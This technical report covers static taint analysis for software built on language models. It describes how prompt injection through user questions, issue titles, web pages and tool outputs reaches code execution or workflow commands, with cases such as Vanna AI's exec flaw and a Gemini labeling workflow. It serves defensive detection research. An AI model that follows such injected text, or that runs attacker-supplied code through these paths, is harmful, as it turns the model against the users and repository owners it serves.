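# Static taint analysis of applications built on language models

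## What taint analysis is, and why a model call interrupts it

Static taint analysis is a method for finding security flaws in software without running it. A program called an analyzer reads an application's code and follows data that an attacker can write, such as the text in a web form, to see whether it may reach an operation that can do harm, such as a database command. Researchers have applied the method to web applications for two decades. Many newer applications pass some of that data through a large language model first, and the application's code does not show what the model does with it.

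One example is Vanna AI, a Python library for querying databases in plain language. When a user types a question, the library has a model turn it into a query in SQL, the standard database language. It runs the query and can then chart the result. To draw the chart, the library sends the model a second prompt, which contains the question, the SQL query and a description of the result table, and asks for plotting code in Python. The library passes the model's response to Python's `exec` function, which runs any code it receives. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), by JFrog, a security company that found the flaw, shows that a suitably worded question makes the model add an attacker's commands to the plotting code, which the library then runs. Charting was on by default.

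The flaw is CVE-2024-5565 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2024-5565 Detail* (2024), classifies it as code injection, a type of flaw that long predates language models. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-561* (2026), an advisory for users of Python packages, rates its severity at 8.1 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 9.2 on the next. Another researcher, Tong Liu, found it independently. After JFrog disclosed the flaw, Vanna's maintainer published a hardening guide for users.

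The library's code shows the question going into the prompt and the model's answer going into `exec`, but it doesn't contain the step that turns the prompt into the answer.

### A program without a model

The basic terms are easiest to learn on a program that calls no model. These five lines look up a user by name:

```
1  name  = form.get("name")
2  where = " WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
3  query = "SELECT * FROM users" + where
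4  rows  = db.execute(query)
5  show(rows)
```

Line 1 reads what a visitor typed into a web form. It is a source, a point where data that an attacker can write enters the program. Line 4 is a sink, an operation that can do harm if attacker-influenced data reaches it. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL in place of a name can change the command and read every user's record. *Finding Security Vulnerabilities in Java Applications with Static Analysis* (Livshits and Lam, 2005), an early and influential treatment of the problem, uses nearly the same program as its first example.

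The analyzer marks `name` as tainted at line 1, then applies propagation rules to determine where the taint spreads. Joining a tainted string to a fixed one gives a tainted string, so `where` becomes tainted at line 2 and `query` at line 3, and the taint reaches the sink. A variable that passes taint from one step to the next is called a carrier. Taint can spread even when the value changes. GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, part of the manual for its CodeQL analyzer, gives the example `y = x + 1`, where `y` holds a different number from `x` but whoever controls `x` still influences `y`.

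Real programs call thousands of library functions, and the analyzer often has no source code for them. For each of these functions, it instead needs a dataflow summary, a statement of which inputs of a call can influence its output. For a function that joins two strings, the summary is that both inputs influence the result. Livshits and Lam supplied such summaries for Java's string routines. If the summary for one of these routines is missing, the analyzer loses the mark there and misses the flaw at line 4.

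Now suppose the developer adds a check after line 1 that lets a name through only if it appears on a fixed list. That check is a sanitizer, an operation on the data that removes the danger. In Livshits and Lam's scheme, taint does not pass through a sanitizing routine, so the path ends there. But the routine removes the danger only if the developer writes it correctly. Vanna's library passes the model's plotting code through a function with "sanitize" in its name before running it, and JFrog's attack still worked.

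A guard is a condition on who or what can trigger the path. If only administrators can open the page with the form, the path from line 1 to line 4 is still in the code, but an outsider cannot use it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines guards in workflows, the automated jobs that run when something happens in a GitHub repository. For some of these jobs, the guard is a list of users who may start them. If a maintainer sets that list to a wildcard, anyone can start the job.

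### Static and dynamic analysis, and their errors

Dynamic taint analysis attaches the marks while the program runs. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley point out in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* that it only has to consider one execution at a time, which keeps it simple and lets it use exact run-time information. But it covers only the executions it observes. For the five-line program, somebody would have to start the application and submit the form, and the result would hold only for that submission. A static analysis covers every route through the code it can read, including routes no user has ever taken.

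However, static analysis can't settle questions that can be answered only by running the program. Livshits and Lam give an example in which a program adds the attacker's text to one text buffer and builds the database query from another. If the two variables might refer to the same object in memory, the query might contain the attacker's text, so a cautious analyzer reports a flaw. If the variables never refer to the same object, the report is a false alarm.

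An analysis over-approximates when it reports every flow that could happen, along with some that cannot. Specialists call such an analysis sound because it misses no real flow within its scope. Livshits and Lam warn that even a sound analysis misses errors when its list of sources and sinks is incomplete.

Summaries can over-approximate too. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026) describes the most general summary of a function, which sends taint from every input to every output. It is sound by construction, and nobody has to read the function to write it. In the paper's running example, a function takes a web request and a log, writes the request's contents to the log, and returns either nothing or a fixed error message. Content flows only from the request to the log. The most general summary would also taint the error message, so every later use of that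 message at a sink would raise a false alarm.

Two ratios measure the errors. Say an application contains 10 real flows from a source to a sink, and an analyzer reports 12 flows, of which 8 are real. Precision is the share of reported flows that are real, 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of real flows that the analyzer reports, 8 out of 10, or 80%. Researchers often combine the two into their harmonic mean, F1, which is 73% here. Livshits and Lam's tool found 29 errors in nine applications and raised 12 false alarms, a precision of 71%. All 12 false alarms came from a single application. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a complete list of the real flows, which doesn't exist for most applications.

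### A model in the middle

Here is the program again, with a model writing the query:

```
1  question = form.get("question")
2  prompt   = "Write an SQL query that answers: " + question
3  query    = model(prompt)
4  rows     = db.execute(query)
5  show(rows)
```

The source is still line 1 and the sink is still line 4. Line 2 fills in a prompt template, which is fixed wording with one or more placeholders that the program replaces with values at run time. Here the value is the visitor's question. Line 3 sends the finished prompt to the model, often over the network to another company's computers, and gets text back.

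Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, write such a call as

o = M(T[p1, ..., pn])

where T is the template, p1 to pn are the values in its placeholders, M is the model and o is the output that the rest of the program uses. The five-line program has one placeholder. Vanna's charting step has three, and one of them holds the result of an earlier model call. With q for the question, s for the SQL query, d for the description of the result table and c for the plotting code, and leaving out the other material in the first prompt, the library computes

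s = M(T1[q])
c = M(T2[q, s, d])

and then runs c. The question thus reaches the second prompt directly and also inside s, and JFrog found that an attacker can use either way in.

In many applications the model's output also determines what the program does next. An agent is a program that gives a model a task and uses the model's outputs to choose the steps. It acts through tool calls. In a tool call, the output o names a function and its arguments in a format the program can parse, and the program runs that function. *TaintP2X* lists file access, code execution and database queries among the operations that models can trigger this way. Wang and colleagues describe agents in GitHub workflows that sort bug reports, review and edit code, and run shell commands. These agents may inherit the workflow's permissions and credentials.

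Prompt injection makes these arrangements dangerous. The attacker writes text that ends up in a placeholder, and the model follows it as an instruction, although the developer meant it as data to process. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application, as with the question in Vanna. In indirect injection, the application takes the text from another source, such as a document, a web page or a bug report. The attacker then doesn't need to use the application, and the person whose request triggers the attack may not know about it.

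Prepared statements, which Livshits and Lam recommend, protect databases against injection. The program fixes the SQL command first and supplies the visitor's values separately, so the values never become part of the command. Prompts have no equivalent. The developer's instructions and the attacker's text reach the model through the same channel, which JFrog regards as a design weakness. Some developers add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions, but Wang and colleagues don't count this as a sanitizer because it is only more text in the context that the attacker is trying to influence.

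The harm an injection can do depends on what the program does with o. JFrog calls an injection isolated when the model isn't connected to anything that acts, so the damage stays within the generated text. It calls an injection integrated when the output feeds command execution or a decision. Static taint analysis can help distinguish the two, because the path from o to a sink is ordinary code.

### The missing summary

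The difficulty arises at line 3, where taint has reached `prompt` and the analyzer needs a summary of `model` to determine whether `query` is tainted too.

There are ways to get a summary of an ordinary function. Kishor and colleagues use a language model to propose a summary, then check it against the function's code. They generated 97 summaries for functions in six large programs and proved them sound for 93% of the functions covered. This method requires code to check against, and M has none that would help. Even when a developer has the model's full program and weights, the program performs the same arithmetic for every prompt, and reading it does not reveal what will happen to a visitor's question.

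No single summary would fit all calls, either. Xu and colleagues observe that a placeholder's content may come back word for word, reworded, condensed, reduced to a single decision, or not at all, depending partly on the template. If the template is an instruction to translate a visitor's message into French, most of the content survives, but if it is a yes-or-no question about whether the message is polite, an attacker can influence only which of the two words comes back.

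The gap can be stated exactly. Let reach(pi) be true when the content of placeholder pi shows up in the output. Xu and colleagues' rule is then

o is tainted if and only if, for some i, pi is tainted and reach(pi) is true.

An analyzer that reads only code can determine whether pi is tainted but not the value of reach(pi), so it must assume the same value for every placeholder, either true or false. Assuming true amounts to the bridging rule, which taints a model's output whenever its prompt is tainted.

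An application might have 20 places where a tainted prompt goes into a model and the output reaches a sink, with attackers able to get harmful content through in 5 of them. If reach is set to false everywhere, the analyzer reports nothing, so recall is zero and it would miss a flaw like Vanna's. Setting reach to true everywhere makes it report all 20, which gives 100% recall but 25% precision, and a developer has to work through 15 false alarms to find the 5 real flaws. To report fewer false alarms without missing every flaw, the analyzer needs information from outside the program text, which Xu and colleagues obtained by running prompts and comparing inputs with outputs.

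Widely used analyzers have tended to lose track of tainted data at a model call. Xu and colleagues report that CodeQL and Semgrep treat a model's output as opaque and do not mark it as tainted. GitHub's release notes for CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026) announce a check for JavaScript and TypeScript that reports user data reaching a system prompt, the part of the input in which developers put a model's standing instructions. Because the prompt itself is the sink, the analyzer needs no summary of the model. GitHub's help page for the check, *System prompt injection*, advises developers to keep user input out of system prompts altogether. Vanna's library puts the user's question in the system prompt, but the check does not cover it because it is written in Python.

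A taint check that ends at the prompt catches untrusted input in prompts early. However, it cannot rank these findings by severity, because the path to the prompt is the same whether the program then displays the model's answer or runs it as code.

### The existential question

Once an analyst has picked a rule for the model call, the rest is a search through a graph. Its nodes are the values and operations in the program, and an edge from u to v means that data may pass from u to v. Wang and colleagues write u ⇝ v when a path of such edges leads from u to v. With Src for the set of sources and Snk for the set of sinks, the question is whether

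there exist s in Src and t in Snk such that s ⇝ t.

An existential taint check reports a finding when at least one path runs from a source to a sink. In 2005, Livshits and Lam defined a security violation this way, as a sequence of objects that begins at a source and ends at a sink, with each object derived from the one before it. Sanitizers fit into this definition by removing edges. Guards usually require a second test. For example, Wang and colleagues' tool first finds a path, then examines the conditions on the workflow to see whether an outsider could trigger it.

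The analysis reports a flow if it finds even one path, and it treats every edge on that path alike. An edge that represents joining two strings counts the same as an edge through M, which represents an assumption about what a model will do. This hardly matters in the program without a model, because an attacker's quotation mark at line 1 always reaches line 4 unchanged. In Vanna, every path from the question to `exec` crosses at least one model call, and JFrog had to run the library to show that the attacker's commands appeared in the model's output. The rest of this report examines how reliable a reported flow is when nobody has run such a test.

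## Propagation rules for programs and workflows that call a model

Analyzers that carry taint across a model call follow one of two conventions. Some treat every model output as a new taint source, whatever was in the prompt. Others apply the bridging rule, under which an output is tainted only if the prompt was.

The security company Snyk (2024) adopted the output-as-source convention when it extended its analyzer, Snyk Code, to applications that use language models. Snyk Code treats anything returned by a supported library, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face, as a source, even if the developer hardcoded the prompt. *Agent Audit* (2026), which describes an analyzer for agents, lists the return value of `chain.invoke()`, a common way to call a model in LangChain, as a source alongside data from web requests. TaintP2X, He and colleagues' analyzer for Python programs,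 starts from this convention and ends with a check on the prompt. TaintAWI, Wang and colleagues' analyzer for GitHub workflows, uses the bridging rule.

The difference shows up in four programs that each insert a model's output into a database command:

| What the model receives | Can an attacker put harmful text in the command? | Output as source | Bridging rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed request to count yesterday's orders | No | Reports | Silent |
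| A visitor's question, to turn into SQL | Yes | Reports | Reports |
| A visitor's message, with an interface that permits only "polite" or "rude" as the answer | No, only choose the word | Reports | Reports |
| A fixed request to look up the latest customer review online and record it | Yes, by writing the review | Reports | Silent |

The output-as-source convention raises a false alarm on the fixed request about orders. The bridging rule avoids that alarm but misses the attack through the review, because the review's text reaches the model while it is running and no program value carries that text into the prompt. Both conventions raise a false alarm on the one-word answer. Avoiding that false alarm requires a finer rule, such as the one by Xu and colleagues, which uses labels for individual placeholders.

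Wang and colleagues advise workflow authors to put only an issue's number in the prompt and let the agent fetch the issue's text with a restricted command. Following this advice removes the warning because of the gap in the bridging rule. An attacker doesn't write the number, so the rule treats the output as clean, even though the attacker's text still reaches the model. The change may well make an attack harder, but the missing warning isn't evidence of that.

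Output-as-source has gaps too. Because the analysis begins after the model call, it cannot show whose text was in the prompt or whether a guard would have stopped that person. It also misses harm done during the call. For example, an agent with shell access can delete files and then return a harmless sentence, but the analyzer tracks only the returned text.

The bridging rule in effect applies the most general summary to a model. TaintP2X is built on Pysa, an open-source analyzer maintained by the Pyre project. According to Pyre's manual, Pysa makes the same assumption about any function it lacks information about, but developers can turn this off for individual functions.

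### Programs: TaintP2X

An analyzer that treats model outputs as sources has to recognize the calls that produce them. He et al. compiled a list of 97 interfaces. Of these, 49 belong to model providers, such as Anthropic's `messages.create()`, and 48 belong to gateways, libraries like LangChain and litellm that wrap the providers' interfaces. Two of the researchers searched papers, technical reports and public code separately and then merged their lists. They don't claim the list is complete.

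Developers often wrap such a call in a function and use only that function elsewhere. TaintP2X looks for these wrappers in three steps. First, it parses the code to find every use of a listed interface, including uses under another name, as when a program imports `litellm` as `llm`. Next, it extracts the function or class around each use. Finally, it uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether the wrapper should count as a source too. Adding the wrappers raised the number of candidate paths from 218 to 263 in a scan of public repositories, although in principle ordinary propagation would carry the taint out through the wrapper's return value.

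At the other end, the tool has 236 sink functions in five categories, which include code execution, database queries, file access and network requests. This simplified program shows how it connects the two ends:

```
def ask(text):
    return litellm.completion(text)

def draw(question):
    code = ask("Write plotting code for: " + question)
    exec(code)

def greet():
    show(ask("Write a one-line greeting"))

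def tidy():
    os.system("rm -r /tmp/charts")
```

Within each function, TaintP2X draws an edge from each statement that sets a variable to the statements that use it later. In `draw`, one such edge runs from the line that sets `code` to `exec(code)`. The tool then works across functions in both directions. Going forward from the sources, `ask` returns a model's output, so `draw` and `greet` both receive tainted data. Going backward from the sinks, `draw` calls `exec` and `tidy` calls `os.system`. With S_f for the set of functions the forward pass reaches and S_b for the set the backward pass reaches, the tool keeps

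I = S_f ∩ S_b.

This drops `greet`, which never leads to a sink, and `tidy`, which never receives a model's output. It keeps `draw`.

A function can belong to both sets without connecting a source to a sink. For example, it might ask a model for a chart title and then delete old files with a fixed command that doesn't include the title. TaintP2X therefore checks, for each function in I, that a data-flow path runs through it from a source to a sink.

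So far the tool has ignored the prompt, and `draw` would produce the same path if its prompt were a fixed string. TaintP2X now reconstructs how the program builds the prompt, using local variables, function arguments and constants defined elsewhere in the file. It discards the path if the prompt consists only of hardcoded text and constants, and keeps it if the prompt contains user input, a function parameter or another value that varies at run time. It keeps the path in `draw` because the prompt contains the parameter `question`.

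This test is looser than the bridging rule because it counts a parameter as controllable even without evidence that an attacker's data reaches it. If the only caller of `draw` is a nightly job that passes in "sales by month", a bridging analysis would report nothing, while TaintP2X would still report a path. But the looser test suits libraries such as Vanna, where the code that reads the user's question may be in somebody else's application, and the parameter is often the only visible sign that an attacker could supply input.

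The last check concerns sanitizers. He et al. give the example of a chain containing a function named `validate_sql_query`, which checks for only two unsafe patterns, `OR 1=1` and `UNION`. Despite its name, the function would miss the command `DROP TABLE users`, which contains neither. TaintP2X uses a language model to examine the chain one function at a time. The model receives the conclusions about the earlier functions, can search the code for missing context, and assesses whether the sanitizers work and whether an attacker could exploit the chain as a whole.

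Both the wrapper search and this final verdict depend on a language model's reading of the code. Three security experts audited 100 paths that had gone through these steps, and their agreement with the tool had a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. When He and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude, consistency was above 96% for the wrapper search and 91% for the final verdicts. The audit is the better evidence, because several models can make the same mistake. Neither test covers paths that never reached the language model. The underlying engine loses track of data when a program loads modules dynamically or generates code at run time, which He and colleagues note is common in applications of this kind.

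### Workflows: TaintAWI

A GitHub workflow is a configuration file, and much of its data moves through channels that an analyzer for Python or JavaScript doesn't follow. An event, such as a user opening an issue, starts one or more jobs, each of which is a series of steps. Each step either runs a script or calls an action, a reusable component that often comes from another developer. Steps and jobs pass data through named outputs and environment variables.

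An action's code is outside the workflow file, so TaintAWI needs a summary for every action that calls a model. The summary lists the inputs that become prompts, the outputs that contain text from the model, and the settings that restrict who may start the action. It also records whether the action is agentic, meaning that the model inside it can use tools, run commands or edit files. Wang and colleagues had a language model extract these summaries from the documentation and metadata of 1,033 actions. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 and agreed with 95.9% of the fields. They manually reviewed the full summaries of the most widely used actions.

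TaintAWI first translates the workflow file into an intermediate representation, a uniform set of records that is easier to analyze than the original text. It has three levels:

- `WorkflowIR` holds the events that start the workflow, its permissions and its jobs.
- `JobIR` holds a job's conditions, permissions, outputs and steps, along with the other jobs it waits for.
- `StepIR` holds the action or script that a step runs, with its inputs, environment variables and conditions.

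From these records the tool builds a graph,

G = (V, E_cf, E_df, α).

The nodes V are values, such as an issue's title, and places where something runs, such as a script. The data-flow edges E_df are as described earlier, and a control-flow edge in E_cf from u to v means that execution may proceed from u to v. The function α attaches details to each node, such as its job, its step and its position in the file. TaintAWI first draws the edges within a single workflow file, then resolves references that cross steps, jobs or workflows, and finally uses the summaries to mark which nodes are prompts and which are model outputs.

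Five rules operate on this graph. In them, τ(v) = ⊤ means that node v is tainted and, as before, u ⇝ v means that a path of data-flow edges leads from u to v. For a call to an action A, Prompt(A) is the set of inputs that become prompts, and Output(A) is the set of outputs that a model or agent produces.

1. **Source initialization.** If u ∈ Src, then τ(u) = ⊤.
2. **Data propagation.** If τ(u) = ⊤ and u ⇝ v, then τ(v) = ⊤.
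3. **Prompt-to-agent detection.** If τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A) and A is agentic, report a prompt-to-agent path.
4. **Output bridging.** If τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A) and v ∈ Output(A), then τ(v) = ⊤.
5. **Prompt-to-script detection.** If τ(v) = ⊤, v ∈ Output(A), v ⇝ w and w is a sink in the later workflow, report a prompt-to-script path.

Source initialization and data propagation are ordinary taint analysis. Prompt-to-agent detection treats the prompt as the sink, as GitHub's CodeQL check for system prompts does, but TaintAWI applies this rule only to agentic actions, where harm can occur before the model returns anything. Output bridging carries taint from the prompt to the model's output, although the graph has no data-flow edge between them. When Wang and colleagues turned off output bridging, TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496 cases they had confirmed by hand, and none of the prompt-to-script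 paths.

Their main example is a workflow in the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When someone opens an issue there, the workflow asks Codex to choose suitable labels and then attaches them. In Wang and colleagues' simplified version, taint moves from the issue's title to the labeling command as follows:

| Node | Why it is tainted | What TaintAWI reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `github.event.issue.title`, the title of the issue | Rule 1: an outsider can write it | |
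| `prompt`, an input of `codex-action` in the job `get-labels` | Rule 2: the prompt template has a placeholder for the title | **Prompt-to-agent path** (rule 3) |
| `final-message`, an output of the same action | Rule 4: the prompt is tainted | |
| `labels`, an output of the job `get-labels` | Rule 2: it forwards the message | |
| `LABELS`, an environment variable in the job `apply-labels` | Rule 2: it receives the first job's output | |
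| `labels`, a shell variable in the script | Rule 2: the script extracts the label names from `LABELS` | |
| `gh issue edit`, the command that attaches the labels | Rule 2: the label names are among its arguments | **Prompt-to-script path** (rule 5) |

The issue's body takes the same route. The workflow file determines every step in the table except the one from `prompt` to `final-message`, which depends on what the model does.

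TaintAWI then checks whether an outsider can start the job. By default, only users with write access to the repository can run OpenAI's action, according to its documentation, *Codex GitHub Action*. The labeling workflow has to run on bug reports from the public, so it uses a wildcard to allow all users. The full file, OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, also runs the first job only in OpenAI's own repository, and only when someone opens an issue or adds a particular label. An analyzer shouldn't count this condition as a guard against outsiders, because an attacker can satisfy it by opening an issue. The check for guards removed 362 of the 881 workflows in which TaintAWI found a path.

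The same two reports can also leave out much of what is in the full file. The file requires Codex to answer with a list of strings but doesn't restrict them to existing labels, so the path from title to command is real. However, the script quotes each string before passing it on, which keeps the shell from running it as a command, and the issue number comes from GitHub, not the model. An attacker who controls Codex's answer can therefore do little more than choose the labels on the issue being processed. The job that runs Codex can only read the repository's contents, and a separate job has permission to change issues.

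If the script pasted Codex's answer into a shell command without quotation marks, the attacker might be able to run their own commands, and rule 5 would produce the same kind of report. Analysts have to read the script to tell these cases apart. OpenAI's documentation advises developers to sanitize issue text before putting it in a prompt and to check it for hidden text, but the labeling workflow inserts the title and body unchanged.

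TaintAWI misses paths when it has no summary for an action or when the summary is out of date. Its analysis of shell scripts is also limited and can lose track of data in complicated commands or in scripts spread over several files.

### Agents: recovering edges that the code does not contain

In the labeling workflow, the order of the steps is fixed. In many agent programs, the model's output determines which tool runs next. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, discuss a program of roughly this form:

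```
ops      = Agent(tools=[send_email])
research = Agent(tools=[web_search], handoffs=[ops])
run(research, "Find this week's news and email it to Alice")
```

The research agent can search the web and hand the task to the operations agent, which can send email. But no line of code calls `web_search` or `send_email` directly. The developer puts these functions on a list, and the agent framework (the library that runs the agents) calls one when a model's output names it. Ordinary analyzers draw an edge from one function to another only where they find a call in the code, so they miss the connection between an agent and its tools.

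An analyzer can treat function parameters as sources, since a model supplies their values when the function is a tool. *Agent Audit* does this and gives findings inside tool functions a base confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for ordinary functions. This approach can expose a dangerous tool without information about the agents that use it, but it can't show whether text from a web page could end up in an email, because that depends on how the program connects the agents.

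The analyzer AgentFlow reconstructs these connections from the declarations. Its authors modeled 143 constructs, such as the `tools` and `handoffs` lists, in five agent frameworks. For each construct they specified what it means for the flow of control and data. AgentFlow finds the constructs in a program, traces each name back to its definition, and writes down the result as a set of facts. The example yields, among others,

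Call(ResearchAgent, WebSearch)
Transfer(ResearchAgent, OpsAgent)
Call(OpsAgent, SendEmail).

In the original program the email tool also requires a person's approval, which adds the fact BranchIf(ApprovalPolicy, SendEmail).

AgentFlow turns the facts into an agent dependency graph. Its nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools and other capabilities, memory, and control policies such as the approval requirement. Three sets of edges connect them:

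- Component edges record what belongs to what, for example that the email tool belongs to the operations agent.
- Control-flow edges record which tool or agent may run next. Here one edge leads from the operations agent to the approval policy and another from the policy to the email tool.
- Data-flow edges record where information may go: from prompts to agents, into and out of tools, between agents, and into and out of memory.

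With these edges, the text of a web page has a route from the search tool to the research agent, then to the operations agent and into an email. Shared memory can also be a route if one agent writes to a store that another reads. AgentFlow over-approximates by adding an edge for every tool the framework would permit, without predicting which one the model will choose.

To find risky programs, the authors search the graph for a prompt p, an agent a and a sensitive capability c that satisfy three conditions:

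- p ⇝ a along data-flow edges,
- a ⇝ c along control-flow edges, and
- a data-flow edge leads directly from a to the arguments of c.

For the example, the search returns the user's request, the operations agent and the email tool. The research agent can reach the email tool only by handing the task over, so it fails the last condition. The search, as defined in AgentFlow, has no condition on control policies, so it reports the path even though a person must approve each email. It also does not test whether an attacker can write to the prompt. A finding from AgentFlow is therefore weaker than one from TaintAWI, which starts from text that an outsider can write and then looks for guards.

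Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with two existing tools, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, on 60 projects. AgentFlow completed 59 of them and recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project. Agent-Wiz completed all 60, with a median of 4 nodes and no edges. Agentic Radar failed on 29 and had medians of 2.5 nodes and 2 edges. AgentFlow found 1,222 data-flow edges in total, and the other two found none because neither models data flow between agents and tools. These figures measure how much each tool produced, not how much of it was correct. In a separate test on 100 projects, they used AgentFlow to compile inventories of agents and their components. It completed 98 and listed 1,008 links between components, such as which agent has which tool.

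They then ran the search for risky paths on 5,399 public Python projects and got 4,357 findings in 238 of them, or 4.4%. The share varied widely by framework:

| Framework | Constructs modeled | Projects | Projects with findings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain/LangGraph | 27 | 3,823 | 133 | 3.5% |
| CrewAI | 15 | 947 | 10 | 1.1% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 48 | 442 | 63 | 14.3% |
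| LlamaIndex | 22 | 146 | 27 | 18.5% |
| Semantic Kernel | 31 | 41 | 5 | 12.2% |

CrewAI's low share may mean that its users build safer agents, or that 15 constructs are too few to recover the connections in their programs. The counts alone are not enough to tell which. The most common danger was sending data externally, found in 129 projects, followed by file access in 74, database queries in 42 and execution of commands or code in 41. Some projects had more than one of these dangers.

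Two authors read the source code behind 100 reports and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities, a precision of 73%. In 25 of the 27 false alarms the path was valid, but they considered the operation at its end harmless. Thirteen of these operations only read local files, seven only read from a database, and five were calculators with restricted input. The graph therefore contained a valid path in 98 of the 100 cases, and most of the lost precision comes from deciding what counts as a sink. That decision is open to dispute, since He et al. count arbitrary file reading as a vulnerability. If all 13 file-reading cases counted here, precision would rise to 86%.

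A further check of 100 agents that had sensitive tools but no report found 9 missed risks. The usual causes were tools attached at runtime and the developers' own wrappers. Estimating recall from this check would require knowing how many such agents the 5,399 projects contain. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per project, so speed was not a serious obstacle.

AgentFlow's graph doesn't include what a tool's code does with its arguments. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) illustrates why this matters with three tools that contain the same command-execution call. One passes the agent's input to the call. Another first overwrites the input with a constant, so the agent can't influence the command. The third checks the input against a list of allowed values. Cui's analyzer, AgentSecGraph, traces the inputs of a sensitive operation backward through the surrounding code and notes possible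 guards.

In 67 repositories of agent software, AgentSecGraph found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations. It traced an input from a recognized source to 41% of them and found signs of a guard for 13%. The 59% without a traced source may still be unsafe, because the tracing is mostly local and can miss a source elsewhere in the program.

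## The carriers through which taint moves

Even with a good rule for model calls, an analyzer loses a flow if the data passes through a carrier it doesn't track. In a small program, the carriers are variables. Applications built on language models also keep data in prompts, conversation histories, workflow outputs, files and memory stores, and the analyzer must handle each kind differently.

A workflow that Google published as an example for its Gemini action on GitHub uses many of them. It collects issues from a repository, has the Gemini model choose labels for them, and then applies the labels. Simplified and with some names changed, it works like this:

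```
job triage
  step find:    gh issue list --json number,title,body > open.json
                echo "found=$(cat open.json)" >> $GITHUB_OUTPUT
  step gemini:  ISSUES  = steps.find.outputs.found
                prompt  = "Issues to triage: " + ISSUES
  job output:   triaged = steps.gemini.outputs.summary

job apply-labels
  TRIAGED = needs.triage.outputs.triaged
  for item in parse(TRIAGED):
      setLabels(item.number, item.labels)
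```

Wang and colleagues, who built TaintAWI, found that an attacker could write an issue that made this workflow change the labels on a different issue. Google has since fixed the flaw. The attacker's text moves from a command's result to a file, then to a step output, an environment variable, a prompt, the model's answer, a job output and another environment variable before it influences `setLabels`. An analyzer that loses track of the text at any of these points misses the path.

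### Incoming text

When an event starts a GitHub workflow, GitHub supplies a record of that event. The type of event determines which fields an outsider can write. For a new issue, these are the title and body; a pull request adds the branch name and commit messages. TaintAWI therefore chooses its sources by event type. In a web application, request parameters carry outside input in the same way. If the list of sources omits a field, the analyzer misses every path that begins there.

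A serialized object is a structured record that a program has turned into a single string. In a GitHub workflow, the expression `toJson(github.event)` serializes the whole event record. The resulting string contains every field that an attacker writes, but the expression names none of them, so a search for names such as `issue.title` would miss it. TaintAWI treats the whole expression as a source.

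Using one taint mark for a whole serialized record can cause false alarms, because the record also holds values that GitHub sets, such as the issue number. A later step may parse the record and use only the number, but the analyzer would still treat the number as tainted. To avoid this, the analyzer must keep a separate mark for each field, both when the program serializes the record into a string and when it parses the string again.

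The Gemini workflow gets its text from a command that lists issues, not from the event record, so an analyzer that starts only from event fields has nothing to mark as tainted. Agents that search the web, read email or retrieve documents pose the same problem, because their code contains the call but not the text it returns. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of software that runs agents locally, notes that taint analyses for JavaScript and TypeScript typically start from web requests. It proposes adding retrieved documents, tool outputs and the arguments that models choose for tools as starting points.

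For each tool, the analyzer needs a summary of whether an outsider can write any of the text the tool returns. A tool that the developer's own company runs can still return an attacker's text. For example, a search of internal documents is a taint source if customers can upload some of those documents.

### Prompts and conversation history

To follow data into a prompt, an analyzer must match each value to its placeholder. This is easy when the program joins strings on one line, but harder when the template is in another file. Several of the GitHub actions that Wang and colleagues studied allow separate template files.

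An analyzer can also mark too much as tainted here. *Sightline* (2026) describes a model call with two placeholders whose output, a short decision, depends only on the first. If the analyzer taints the output because of the second placeholder, it also taints everything later computed from that output, an effect known as label creep.

Agents make label creep worse because they send the model a growing history. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's context at a given step as all the earlier inputs, outputs and model reasoning joined together. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page at step 2 and sends an unrelated email at step 9. The page is still in the context, so the bridging rule taints the email. Treating each model call as independent avoids this false alarm but misses attacks in which the page does change the email.

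A static analyzer has to work out which calls share a history. AgentFlow does this when the developer creates a session object and passes it to the agents. It represents the session as a node that the agents write to and read from. If developers manage the history with their own code instead, the analyzer has to track it through ordinary lists and strings.

### Model outputs

The simplest derived output is free text, which an analyzer can follow like any other string. Structured outputs need more care because a program may check some fields and not others. The Gemini workflow checked the labels the model returned, but not whether the issue number belonged to one of the issues it had sent. If an analyzer keeps a single mark for the whole answer, checking the labels may also remove the mark from the issue number and hide the flaw. Keeping a separate mark for each field would leave the issue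 number tainted.

Tool arguments are harder to follow because the developer's code contains no call to the tool. Cui's AgentSecGraph treats a function's parameters as agent-controlled if it recognizes how the developer registered the function as a tool. Developers can do this in many ways, including with decorators, registration functions and special classes. If the analyzer doesn't recognize the method, the parameters look like those of any internal function. AgentSecGraph found explicit evidence of an agent framework for only 3.1% of the sensitive operations in Cui's collection. Some of the others may have nothing to do with tools, so this figure doesn't show how many tools it missed.

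### Workflow outputs, environment variables and files

In a GitHub workflow, an analyzer has to resolve at least these links between steps and jobs:

| Carrier | How data enters and leaves | What the analyzer must match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step output | A script writes a name and value to `$GITHUB_OUTPUT`, and later steps refer to `steps.<id>.outputs.<name>` | The step's identifier and the output's name |
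| Job output | A job forwards a step output, and a dependent job reads `needs.<job>.outputs.<name>` | The two jobs and the forwarded name |
| Environment variable | The workflow sets it, or a script writes it to `$GITHUB_ENV`, and later scripts read it | The name and the part of the workflow where it applies |
| File | A script or action writes it, and a later step reads it | The file's path |

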